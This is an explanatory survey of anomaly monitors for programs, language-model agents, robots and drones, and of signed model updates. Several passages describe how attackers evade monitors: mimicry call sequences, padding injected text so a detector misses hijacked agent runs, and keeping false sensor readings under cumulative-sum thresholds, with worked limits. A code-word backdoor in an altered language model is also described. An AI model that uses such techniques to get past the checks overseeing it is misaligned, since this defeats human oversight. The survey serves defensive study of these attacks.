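The monitor slides a window three calls wide along this trace and stores every sequence it finds. There are six windows, but two of them are repeats, so the profile contains four sequences:

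- open, read, send
- read, send, close
- send, close, open
- close, open, read

Later, an intruder makes the program write to the second file instead of reading it:

open, read, send, close, open, write, send, close

The first three windows are in the profile. The other three (close, open, write; open, write, send; and write, send, close) are not, because each contains the changed call, so half the windows are unfamiliar. But if the intruder had kept the order of calls and changed only the file name, so that the program sent a list of passwords to the office, all six windows would have matched.

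Forrest and colleagues saved memory by storing pairs of system calls instead of whole windows. For each call, they recorded which calls had followed it one place later, two places later and so on. This method accepts slightly more sequences than storing whole windows would. They tested it mainly on sendmail, which delivers email, using 112 messages that covered as many normal variations as possible, such as long, forwarded and bounced mail. Sendmail made more than 1.5 million system calls, but with windows of six calls the profile needed only about 1,500 pairs. Ten traces of other common programs were clearly different, with 4.8% to 32.1% of their pairs missing from the sendmail profile.

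The team then recorded attacks and errors. The table gives the share of unfamiliar pairs, again with windows of six calls.

| Event | Program | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in through a command-line option | sendmail | 4.1% |
| Break-in through an overlong log message, four runs | sendmail | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Break-in through an old mail alias | sendmail | 0.3% |
| Overwriting a file through the print queue | lpr, a printing program | 1.4% |
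| Two failed break-in attempts | sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two accounts forwarding mail to each other endlessly | sendmail | 1.8% |

Every attack produced unusual behavior, but so did the forwarding loop, which involved no attacker and scored higher than several of the break-ins. An alarm from such a monitor shows only that the program did something absent from the recordings. The cause could be an intruder, a failed attack, a badly configured mail account or a faulty chip, and the score is little help in identifying which.

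The experiment also did not establish the false alarm rate. Forrest and colleagues kept adding normal messages to the profile until they saw no mismatches, and they had not yet tried it on a mail server with real users, whose messages would surely have included something new. They also set no threshold for raising an alarm. They expected the method to miss intruders who log in with someone else's password, and attacks that exploit a brief gap in timing while the program makes its usual calls.

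### Frequencies, states and neural networks

In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion set out to define the operating limits of detectors that use a fixed window. One limit follows from the design, because such a detector checks only sequences as long as its window. Suppose a program's normal runs include "open, read, close" and "read, close, delete", but never "open, read, close, delete". A monitor with a window of three calls would accept the four-call sequence, while one with a window of four would flag it. However, longer windows need more recordings of normal runs, because a long sequence is less likely to have occurred before, even in a healthy program.

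A profile can also store how often each sequence occurs. If a program normally deletes a file after one in 1,000 opens, a single deletion is unremarkable, but fifty in a minute would be unusual. A plain list of permitted sequences would accept both. Forrest and colleagues suggested using a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each possible next call.

A window leaves out whatever happened before it. A state machine avoids this problem by tracking how far a task has progressed and listing the actions permitted at each stage. For the agent that pays invoices, it could allow a payment only after an order check, however many other steps came in between. The control-flow graphs described earlier work similarly, but engineers derive them from the program's code instead of from recordings. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies state machines to agents with structured workflows.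 Its system, Praetor, combines a state machine with checks on the values that the agent passes to its tools.

Neural networks can learn such patterns without anyone choosing the states. DeepLog, an early and influential example published by Min Du and colleagues in 2017, worked on log messages. It reduced each message to a template, so that "lost contact with camera 3" and "lost contact with camera 5" counted as the same event. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, learned from normal logs to predict the next event. DeepLog raised an alarm when the actual event was not among the events the network had rated most likely.

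When a software update rewords a log message, the new wording, such as "camera 3 not responding", looks like a new event to a monitor that uses fixed templates. Language models can recognise that the old and new wordings mean nearly the same thing. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *LLM4Log*, reviewed 145 papers that apply language models to logs. About two thirds of the work was on detecting anomalies or sorting messages into templates. Ma and colleagues warn that these models add delay and cost, and can invent explanations that mislead the people handling an incident.

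In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a neural sequence model, a small recurrent network, on records from AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial runs of language-model agents in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. In some runs, hidden instructions in text that the agent read took over the task. Unlike DeepLog, the network learned from labelled examples of both normal and hijacked runs. It detected 68.2% of the hijacked runs in the test and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the harmless ones. If one run in 50 were hijacked, about three in four of its alarms would be false.

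### Learning an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are programs it can call to search a mailbox, look up an order or make a payment. Each tool call has a name, arguments (such as an amount and an account number) and a result. A monitor can therefore learn normal behavior from a sequence of tool calls, as it would from a trace of system calls, though the sequence is far shorter. The normal runs in one of the tests below averaged fewer than five calls.

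*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns the permitted order of tool calls and the conditions for making them. It needs only the log of a gateway, a program that all tool calls pass through, so it can monitor an agent whose prompts and reasoning are secret.

One example is an agent at a clinic that fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find which departments suit the patient, and then fetches a checklist from each of those departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopaedics and psychiatry. The agent may fetch the two checklists in either order, so a profile made of whole sequences of calls would have to contain both orders.

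TraceAegis avoids this by giving each tool a level. It starts with the tool's earliest position in any recorded run, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the runs. In the example, the keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and the departments on level 3. Tools on the same level can run in any order. TraceAegis then splits each run into short units with one tool from each level, such as "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry".

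Next, a language model reads the arguments and results in each unit and writes a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It merges the rule with rules from other runs that used the same tools, so the condition might become "knee pain or arm pain". When a new run arrives, the monitor splits it in the same way and raises an alarm if a unit has never occurred before. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether their conditions hold. At this stage, the monitor would raise an alarm if the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

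Liu and colleagues tested the system on the clinic agent and on one that submits a company's purchase requests. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. In half of the abnormal runs, a malicious request or tool response caused an unfamiliar order of calls. The other half had a familiar order but a wrong match, such as back pain with psychiatry. The table compares TraceAegis, using the language model DeepSeek-V3, with DeepSeek-V3 judging the runs without a profile. The paper gives no false alarm rates, but its precision and accuracy figures imply those in the last column, for 300 normal runs per agent.

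| Agent and monitor | Unfamiliar order detected | Wrong match detected | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, TraceAegis | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 | 96.3% | 3% |
| Clinic, model alone | 120 of 150 | 113 of 150 | 77.7% | 5% |
| Purchasing, TraceAegis | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 93.3% | 7% |
| Purchasing, model alone | 143 of 150 | 84 of 150 | 75.7% | 4% |

The profile raised the detection rate for both agents, but it also produced more false alarms for the purchasing agent. Without splitting the runs into units, the false alarm rate for the clinic agent would have risen to about 49%. The results also depended on the language model. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis detected 71.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs and raised false alarms on about 22% of the normal ones.

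Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for security flaws. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. In one attack, these instructions made the agent write its report before running its final checks. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered runs, but the researchers do not say how many normal runs it flagged in this test.

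All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, which suits this method. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. It also cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 artificial traces and raised false alarms on 66.7% of normal data.

The best published figures from 2026 look stronger. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents each run as a graph, with a point for every step and arrows for the order of steps, the flow of data and handoffs between agents. A neural network trained only on normal runs and altered copies of them turns each graph into a list of numbers. Skynet groups the normal runs into several typical patterns and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest one. Zhang and colleagues report high detection rates on three test datasets, with false alarms on fewer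 than 1% of normal runs. The same rule flags both attacks and ordinary failures such as a bad plan, so here too an alarm doesn't identify the cause.

These results probably overstate how well Skynet would do in practice. Abbasi and colleagues audited its evaluation and found that the normal and abnormal runs came from different sources. A detector can score well on such a test by telling the sources apart, for example by the length of the runs or the tools used.

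*Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that uses written policies instead of learned ones. A coding agent can run almost any command, so a monitor can tell little about the agent's actions from the name of the tool it uses. Tether traces the system calls that each command makes, uses them to infer what the agent did, and checks that action against policies that take earlier actions into account. Its designers use Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify that the policies meet stated safety requirements. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether detected every violation and raised false alarms on 2.3% to 5.0% of harmless runs. These figures exclude runs with actions that Tether cannot model.

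### Why agents are harder to profile

Forrest and colleagues expected profiles to work because a program's code stays the same and makes its system calls at fixed places. An agent's model, by contrast, chooses each step during the run. If the invoice agent has to look up four independent facts, it can do so in 24 different orders. It can also search the mailbox instead of the database, repeat a failed call or skip a fact it already has. TraceAegis's levels and Skynet's multiple patterns handle some of this variation, but only where it resembles something in the recordings.

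Legitimate tasks use the same tools as attacks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules that required approval before risky actions, such as sending email or moving money. It used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that test whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. The rules flagged 29.3% of normal runs overall. In banking, they detected 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of normal runs, because making payments is a normal part of a banking agent's work. The recordings contained no approvals, so every risky action broke a rule. A company that recorded approvals would get fewer false alarms, but someone would have to approve the payments.

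New tools also cause false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from their recurrent network, as if the agent had received an entirely new set, and the false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The training data had included no unknown tools, so the network's response to one was arbitrary and happened to resemble its response to an attack. Hiding a random fifth of the names during training kept the false alarm rate between 5.3% and 7.0%, but the detector still became worse at telling hijacked runs from harmless ones as more names were hidden.

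The detectors did even worse in a new setting. The team trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. They measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hijacked run a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. For all five, this chance was between 0.47 and 0.52.

One of these detectors, which only weighed the words in each run, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. It scored 0.996 when the team retrained it on AgentDojo, where five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the normal ones. The detector had learned the wording of each collection, which is of little use against an attacker who uses different wording. Six of the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited did not test for this problem.

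A monitor can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing each action with the user's request instead of with past runs. AlignmentCheck, a tool from Meta, gives a language model the request and the agent's actions so far, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. This method can handle tasks that nobody has requested before. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 3.8% of normal ones. On AgentDrift, which includes harmless runs designed to be difficult, it flagged 31.3% of the harmless runs. The AgentDojo result may overstate how well the tool works, because Meta had also evaluated it on AgentDojo.

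### Attackers who know the profile

An attacker may try to evade a monitor that flags unfamiliar behaviour by imitating what the program normally does. Wagner and Soto made this the main objection to behavioural profiles in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). They assume that the attacker knows how the monitor works and roughly what its profile contains. This is realistic for common software, because the same version of a program with the same settings behaves much the same everywhere, so the attacker can record a profile on another machine. Taking over a program often involves no system calls, so a monitor that watches these calls has nothing to detect until the attacker starts to act. The attacker can then search the call sequences that the profile accepts for one that includes the harmful steps.

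Wagner and Soto tested the argument on pH, a successor to Forrest's detector. pH caught an ordinary attack on a file server. Using a search program, they then found, within a few hours, a sequence of calls that did similar harm and produced no mismatches. The profile still ruled out several steps of the original attack, including opening an interactive session, so they had to find another way to do damage.

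They checked the new sequence against the profile but did not build the finished attack or run it on a protected machine. They also tried only one attack, one server program and one detector. The result shows that mimicry is possible but gives little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

Someone who hijacks an agent with hidden text has less control than someone running their own code, because the agent's model still chooses the steps. But hiding from the monitor can be easy if it relies on something the attacker writes. Abbasi and colleagues' recurrent network relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned, and its detection rate fell from 68.2% to zero when they added 1,200 characters of padding to the hostile text. They did not test whether the padded text would still have hijacked an agent. Among the eleven evaluations they audited, only Praetor's included attackers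 who adapt to the monitor, so most published detection rates, including those for TraceAegis and Skynet, were measured against attackers who were not trying to hide from the monitor.

Wagner and Soto recommended that monitors examine each call's arguments as well as its name, and researchers later built system-call monitors that learn what normal arguments look like. These monitors can catch an attacker who makes a normal call with a harmful argument, which is the easiest way to evade a monitor that checks only names. For agents, an argument's source can reveal more than its value. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records whether each value came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. An account number that the invoice agent copied from the text of an email would stand out, even if it looked like any other account number. To avoid detection, the attacker would first have to get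 the number into the supplier database. But checking arguments would not reveal that a fraudster had persuaded the agent to pay a genuine invoice twice, because every argument would be normal and come from the expected source.

Monitors can also use a stricter profile. Wagner and Soto advised making it as small and precise as possible, to limit what an attacker can do undetected. This works up to a point, but every legitimate sequence that engineers leave out will trigger a false alarm when it occurs, and an agent with varied work has many legitimate sequences.

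Keeping profiles secret or making them differ between sites is less reliable. Forrest and colleagues hoped that each site would have its own profile, so an attack missed at one site would probably raise an alarm at another. Wagner and Soto replied that an attacker needs only the behaviour that similar machines share, though they did not measure how much protection the differences give. A thousand warehouse robots with identical software would have nearly identical profiles. The invoice agent's profile depends on the company's own suppliers and habits, which are harder to guess from outside, but an intruder who can read the agent's mailbox could learn most of them.

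Some harm involves no unusual system calls. Wagner and Soto give the example of an attacker who alters a mail program so that it changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from the company's chief executive. Flipping a few selected bits in the warehouse robot's weights would probably also leave its system calls in their usual order. The commands to the motors would be wrong, and a monitor could detect that only by checking how the robot moves.

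## How can a robot or vehicle be checked against its expected motion?

An intruder can change a robot's software, but the robot keeps the same mass and motors. A monitor can therefore use the robot's current speed and the known force of its motors to calculate its speed a tenth of a second later. The monitor compares this with the sensor reading and raises an alarm if the two keep differing. Akowuah and Kong use the term "physical invariant" for a property that always holds for a physical system because of the laws of physics. A profile built on such properties needs few recordings, because engineers already know the form of the equations and have to measure only a few numbers, such as the mass.

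The residual is the difference between the sensor reading and the prediction. A large, persistent residual suggests a false sensor reading, a mechanical fault, or altered software somewhere between the command and the motors.

### Predicting the next reading

Suppose the monitor on the warehouse robot makes ten predictions a second. While the robot drives in a straight line, it needs two equations:

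next position = position + 0.1 × speed

next speed = speed + 0.1 × commanded acceleration

For a vehicle that also turns or tilts, engineers put all the positions, speeds and angles into one list, called the state, and write the same thing as:

next state = A × state + B × command

A and B are grids of numbers that describe how the particular vehicle responds.

Even a healthy robot has small residuals, because wheels slip and sensors are noisy. The cumulative-sum test, which Page introduced in 1954, ignores these and adds up the rest:

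new total = old total + size of residual − allowance

If the result is negative, the monitor uses zero instead. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the allowance slightly above the usual residual, so the total stays close to zero while nothing is wrong.

In the example below, the robot is moving at 0.50 metres a second and receives a command to accelerate by 1 metre a second every second. The allowance is 0.03 and the threshold is 0.12. From the third step, the wheel sensor reads about 0.08 too low.

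| Step | Predicted speed | Measured speed | Size of residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The alarm comes at step 5, two tenths of a second after the first false reading, although no single residual is above 0.12. A bump in the floor that produced one residual of 0.10 would only raise the total from zero to 0.07, and three steps with no residual would bring it back to zero.

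Each prediction in the table builds on the one before. On a long drive, small errors in the model would add up, so real monitors keep correcting their predictions with sensor readings, usually through a Kalman filter, which weighs the prediction against the reading according to how reliable each is. But false readings also move the prediction towards them, which shrinks the residual.

### Control invariants

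*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to 11 vehicles, four real and seven simulated. They were eight quadcopters (drones with four rotors), one drone with six rotors and two ground rovers. The team started from standard equations for each type of vehicle and used recorded missions to work out the unknown numbers in them. For one quadcopter, about five flights were enough.

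Choi and colleagues' model describes the vehicle's control software as well as its physics. It predicts the drone's next angle from the angle the drone is supposed to reach. They call the model's equations control invariants. The equations apply to one combination of vehicle and software, and their predictions were noticeably wrong when the same drone ran a different autopilot program.

The monitor averages the squared residuals over a window of up to about five seconds and then starts again from zero, instead of keeping a cumulative sum. In 20 missions with attacks on each vehicle, it detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. It raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle and added less than 2.3% to the running time. The table shows the delays in five tests on real vehicles.

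| Vehicle | What the team changed | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Reading of the sideways tilt | 0.1 seconds |
| Quadcopter | Signal to one motor | 0.1 seconds |
| Quadcopter | A setting of the control software, by a factor of six | 1.1 seconds |
| Rover | Steering signal | 0.1 seconds |
| Rover | GPS position | 0.6 seconds |

The altered setting took longest to detect because the drone kept flying fairly normally at first, then began to circle and gradually lost its balance.

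Twenty normal missions are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. For any one vehicle, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 14% of missions would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 20. The team also made the attacks easier to detect by assuming that the attacker did not know at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, the settings of its control software, or its commands.

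### SAVIOR

Choi and colleagues used linear equations, in which doubling the command doubles the response. This is only roughly true of a quadcopter, whose lift depends on the square of its rotor speeds and on how far it is tilting. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) used 12 nonlinear equations for a quadcopter's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and a smaller set for a car. Its model starts from the motor commands, so it describes the physics but not the control software. *SAVIOR* also replaced the windowed average with the cumulative-sum test.

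The linear model with a three-second window could catch almost every attack on a drone's gyroscope (the sensor that measures rotation) only with a false alarm rate of about 40%. SAVIOR did so with a rate below 2%. It detected a false GPS position after 0.2 seconds and a false camera image on the car after 0.1 seconds. It used about 5.4% of the drone's processor time and 2.3% of the car's.

The 40% probably differs from the earlier study's zero false alarms because Quinonez and colleagues lowered the linear detector's threshold until it caught weak attacks too, while Choi and colleagues tested mostly large disturbances. The model and the statistical test both differed in the comparison, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

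### Deviations too small to raise an alarm

An attacker who knows how much deviation the check allows can stay within that limit. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual detectors respond well to a sudden jump in a sensor's readings but go a long time without raising an alarm when the readings drift slowly.

For the cumulative-sum test, there is a simple limit on what an attacker can do without an alarm. Each step adds the size of the residual to the total and subtracts the allowance, and replacing a negative total with zero can only make the total larger. After n steps, the total is therefore at least the sum of the residuals minus n allowances. If there has been no alarm, the total is no higher than the threshold, so:

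sum of residuals ≤ threshold + n × allowance

Suppose the predictions are exactly right and the robot works out its position by adding up its speed readings. With ten steps a second, the error in its position after one minute is at most:

0.1 × (0.12 + 600 × 0.03) = 1.8 metres

An attacker reaches this limit by making the speed reading 0.15 too low at the first step and 0.03 too low at every later step. The robot then travels 1.8 metres further than its records show and could easily hit a shelf. If the false readings also shift the predictions in the same direction, the error can be larger.

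Halving the allowance would reduce the 1.8-metre error to 0.9 metres, while halving the threshold would reduce it by less than a centimetre. The allowance has to stay above the usual residual, so engineers can halve it only with a better model or better sensors. They can also shorten the time the error has to build up. If the robot corrects its position from a marker on the floor every ten seconds, and the attacker cannot falsify the marker, the error never exceeds about 31 centimetres.

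The windowed detector has a similar weakness. For one of Choi and colleagues' quadcopters, it raised an alarm only when the average squared error in the sideways tilt exceeded 91. By their formula, an attacker could keep the tilt reading 9.5 degrees away from the prediction indefinitely without raising an alarm. They found that a shorter window with the same threshold missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms.

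Quinonez and colleagues measured the damage from attacks designed to stay just below each detector's threshold. In one test, they falsified a drone's altitude reading for 20 seconds. With the linear detector, the drone crashed without an alarm. With SAVIOR, the attacker could use only much smaller false readings, and the drone drifted slowly from its altitude and returned when the attack ended. This is good evidence that a tighter model limits the harm, though it comes from the team that designed SAVIOR.

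A later study, *VIMU* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested SAVIOR, the control-invariant method and its own detector on the same autopilot software. It found that SAVIOR could also miss an attack that crashed a drone. SAVIOR's cumulative-sum test needs a large allowance because a drone's gyroscope picks up a lot of vibration. A false rotation of 0.04 radians a second (about 2.3 degrees a second) stayed within that allowance and crashed the drone.

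The weakness comes from adding up the sizes of the residuals and ignoring their signs. Suppose vibration makes the residuals alternate between +0.05 and −0.05, so their average size is 0.05. If an attacker adds 0.04 to every reading, the residuals become +0.09 and −0.01, and their average size is still 0.05. If the signs are kept, the average rises from zero to 0.04.

VIMU therefore runs a second test alongside the cumulative sum. It keeps a moving average of the residuals with their signs, so the vibration largely cancels out and a constant offset remains:

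new average = λ × residual + (1 − λ) × old average

A smaller λ filters out more vibration but delays the alarm. The test also caps each residual so that a few large ones do not dominate the average.

VIMU detected most gyroscope attacks of 0.04 and 0.06 radians a second, and SAVIOR detected fewer. All the methods detected every attack of 0.3 radians a second or more. Wang and colleagues also tested their more detailed physical model with SAVIOR's cumulative-sum test and again got better results than SAVIOR, so the improvement came at least partly from the model. The model accounts for air resistance, the time rotors take to change speed, and the loss of thrust as the battery runs down.

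VIMU also keeps false readings from corrupting the predictions. It holds each gyroscope reading in a buffer before using it to correct the model. If an alarm comes in the meantime, VIMU discards the buffered readings.

VIMU had no clear advantage in detecting false GPS signals, which vibration affects less. It detected a fixed position error within a second, but took seven to nine seconds, about as long as SAVIOR, to detect an attack that falsified both position and speed to lure a hovering drone away.

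These figures are the best recent guide to what residual checks can do, but they come from tests that used attack code inside the autopilot rather than real sound waves or radio signals. VIMU also assumes that the motors work properly and that nobody has altered the software.

Less noisy sensors further limit how much an attacker can falsify measurements without being detected. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) analyses drones that report measurements to a language model. It calculates that an attacker who multiplies the true values by a constant could go undetected only up to a factor of about 1.02, and that this margin of about 2% shrinks towards zero as the sensor noise does.

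Choi and colleagues suggest a different defence, which they did not test. The vehicle could occasionally switch to other control settings and make a few short manoeuvres. An attacker who does not know the new settings would probably supply readings that do not fit them.

### Wind, load and wear

A tighter model also makes ordinary disturbances stand out more. Suppose the warehouse robot weighs 80 kilograms and picks up a 20-kilogram box. The same push from the motors accelerates it by 0.8 metres a second every second instead of 1. If the monitor still uses the robot's empty weight, the residual grows by 0.02 at each step, and the totals are 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16. The alarm goes off at step 5, as it did with the false sensor. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each load. The warehouse robot could also weigh the box and adjust the mass in its equations.

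Wind has the same effect on a drone. In a simulation by Quinonez and colleagues, a sudden gust made the drone rock from side to side, and SAVIOR raised a false alarm. Adding wind-sensor readings to the model prevented the false alarm. In Choi and colleagues' wind test, the residuals of a quadcopter making a sharp turn stayed small in winds of up to 25 metres a second, which is storm force, and rose sharply at 30. Their detector probably tolerated so much wind partly because its threshold was loose, which also lets a careful attacker disturb the motion more without being detected.

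Wear changes the vehicle gradually, and its effects can be hard to separate from noise. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) reports that drones with partially damaged propellers produced residuals no larger than those of normal flight. The cumulative-sum test eventually raised an alarm on every healthy flight too. A larger allowance would presumably have stopped these false alarms, but it would have hidden more of the damage.

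### Finding the cause

A residual shows that the command, the model and the reading are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. If the warehouse robot's wheel sensor reads 0.92 metres a second when the model predicts 1.00, the residual is 0.08 whether the sensor is wrong, a brake is rubbing, or altered software is sending the motors less current than the recorded command requires.

More sensors can narrow down the cause. If a laser scanner shows the robot passing the shelves at 1.00 metres a second, the wheel sensor is probably wrong. If the scanner also gives 0.92, the robot is slow, and an engineer can measure the current in the motors. A normal current suggests a mechanical fault or a heavy load, while a low current suggests a problem with the software, the wiring or the power supply.

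This reasoning works only if the other measurements are correct. Many drones take a majority vote among three gyroscopes, but sound at the right frequency can disturb two at once. Wang and colleagues point out that the drone may then discard the only correct reading.

SAVIOR's threat model excludes attackers who can falsify every sensor and motor signal, and this exclusion is hard to avoid. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned controllers in mobile-phone networks, constructs two different sequences of events that produce identical measurements. No monitor that relies on those measurements can distinguish them, however good its model is. An intruder who has taken over a robot's whole computer might similarly evade a monitor by supplying readings that match its predictions.

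### When a neural network chooses the movements

Choi and colleagues' model would be hard to use on the warehouse robot because it relies on a simple formula for how the control software responds to an error. No such formula describes a vision-language-action model with seven billion weights. SAVIOR and VIMU avoid this problem by predicting motion from the motor commands. If the network outputs a command to turn left, the monitor can predict how fast the robot will turn without modeling how the network produced the command.

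However, such a monitor cannot detect a bad command that the robot carries out correctly. If an attacker flips a few weights and the network steers the robot towards a person, the motors carry out the command, the sensors report the movement correctly, and the residual stays close to zero. The monitor would also miss the altered gripper command in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because the gripper would open or close as the network commanded. A residual check can reveal a false wheel sensor reading or a command altered on its way to the motors, but detecting altered weights requires the hashes and test inputs described earlier, or a check on the decisions themselves.

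Physics can also help with that check by showing which situations are dangerous whatever the network commands. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.56 metres to stop. A monitor can raise an alarm shortly before the robot gets that close to a shelf, so that a fallback controller still has time to brake.

*Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) applies this idea to a robot that has to keep returning to several areas before its information about them becomes too uncertain. Engineers calculate in advance all the states from which the robot can still keep every uncertainty within its limit. The monitor tests whether the measured state is one of them, which takes the same short time at every step. The monitor treats the controller as a black box, so the method should work with a neural network as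 well as with conventional software. The study demonstrated the method on a real robot in a labyrinth.

A robot can also fail its task without doing anything physically dangerous, for example by putting a box on the wrong table. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models that scores how far a run differs from successful ones and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Altered weights could trigger this alarm, but so could a box that the network never learned to grasp.

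Engineers can also train the network to cope with false readings. *ARMOR* (2025) presents a learned drone controller that completed 87% of its missions under GPS attacks and never crashed, while a less robust controller completed 40% and crashed on half of its missions. The ARMOR controller also did better than two others when the false readings drifted slowly, which is the case that residual tests handle worst. A drone that flies well on false readings still needs a monitor if its operator wants to know about the attack.

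## How can a system be checked when it is supposed to change?

A stored hash or a learned profile describes a system as it was when someone recorded it. But the warehouse robot's manufacturer sends out new software, a model that keeps learning gets new weights, and the agent that pays invoices writes itself notes about suppliers. After any of these changes, the system no longer matches the recorded version, and the mismatch doesn't show whether an attacker was involved.

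A manufacturer knows which bytes an update should contain, so it can supply a new reference with the update. Nobody can supply such a reference for an agent's notes, or for how a robot moves after a year of wear. In those cases, a monitor can check only where a change came from and how large it is.

### Signed updates

A manifest is a list of all the files in a release, with a hash of each one. The manufacturer signs the list with its private key. Before installing the release, the robot verifies the signature, hashes the files it has received and compares the results with the list. It should reject the release if a file is missing, altered or not on the list.

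Signing the whole list is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the new control program with last year's weights, and every signature would be valid even though nobody had tested or approved that combination.

As with single signed files, an attacker could still reinstall an old release that has a known security flaw. To prevent this rollback, the manufacturer puts a version number in the signed manifest, and the robot's protected storage holds a counter that can only go up. Once release 7 is running properly, the robot raises the counter to 7 and then rejects any release with a lower number. Android phones use such a counter, called a rollback index.

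Sometimes the old software is safer, as when Airbus sent many A320s back to an earlier version. If a counter blocked lower version numbers, the manufacturer would have to reissue the old files under a new, higher number. Raising the counter too early is also risky, because a robot that cannot start the new release would then reject the old one too.

A counter doesn't help if an attacker blocks updates, because the robot stays on release 7 and detects nothing wrong. An expiry date in the manifest would reveal the blocked updates, provided the robot has a clock that the attacker cannot set back.

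### Signing models

Model signing applies the same method to a neural network, which usually comes as several files, including weights and settings. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signature is in a separate file, so it works with any model format.

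*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to use such signatures. For very large models, the signing program can hash portions of a file in parallel. The developer should sign the model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. The user should verify the signature after downloading the model, and ideally again just before loading it into memory.

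If the warehouse company then trains the model further on pictures of its own shelves, the hashes of the weights change and the developer's signature no longer matches. The company has to sign the new version itself. It can also record which signed model it started from, so an investigator can trace the robot's weights back to that model.

Adoption has begun but is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports adding the format to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, with a prototype that signs a model automatically when its author uploads it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the signing software an alpha version.

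When the format came out in June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues planned to add the model's version and other details later. A signature without a version number cannot block a rollback, so an operator who relies on such a signature needs a separate record of which release is current.

### Bad models with valid signatures

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows what a signed manifest can and can't detect. The team altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 176 billion weights that anyone can download. The model looks up stored values in a large table, and a small group of other weights controls how those values affect its output. The team changed only those controlling weights, which make up 0.019% of the model.

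Researchers trained an altered version of a model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a nonsense code word. On 115 test requests, it complied 47.8% of the time with the code word and 0.9% without it. The original model complied with 1.7% of the same requests without the code word, so someone who tested both models without knowing the code word would have found nothing suspicious. Another altered version answered 84% of ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87% for the original.

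The team also wrote a program that checks the model's files against a signed manifest. The program accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. Checking only the lookup table would have missed the attack, because the table had not changed.

Fogel and colleagues note that their program cannot detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it. It also cannot detect changes made to the weights after the check, or a compromise of the publisher's build or signing system.

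Such a compromise has already happened with ordinary software. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project whose code many websites use. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the attackers used the project's own release system, so the packages carried valid signed evidence that accurately showed where they came from.

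### Changes during training

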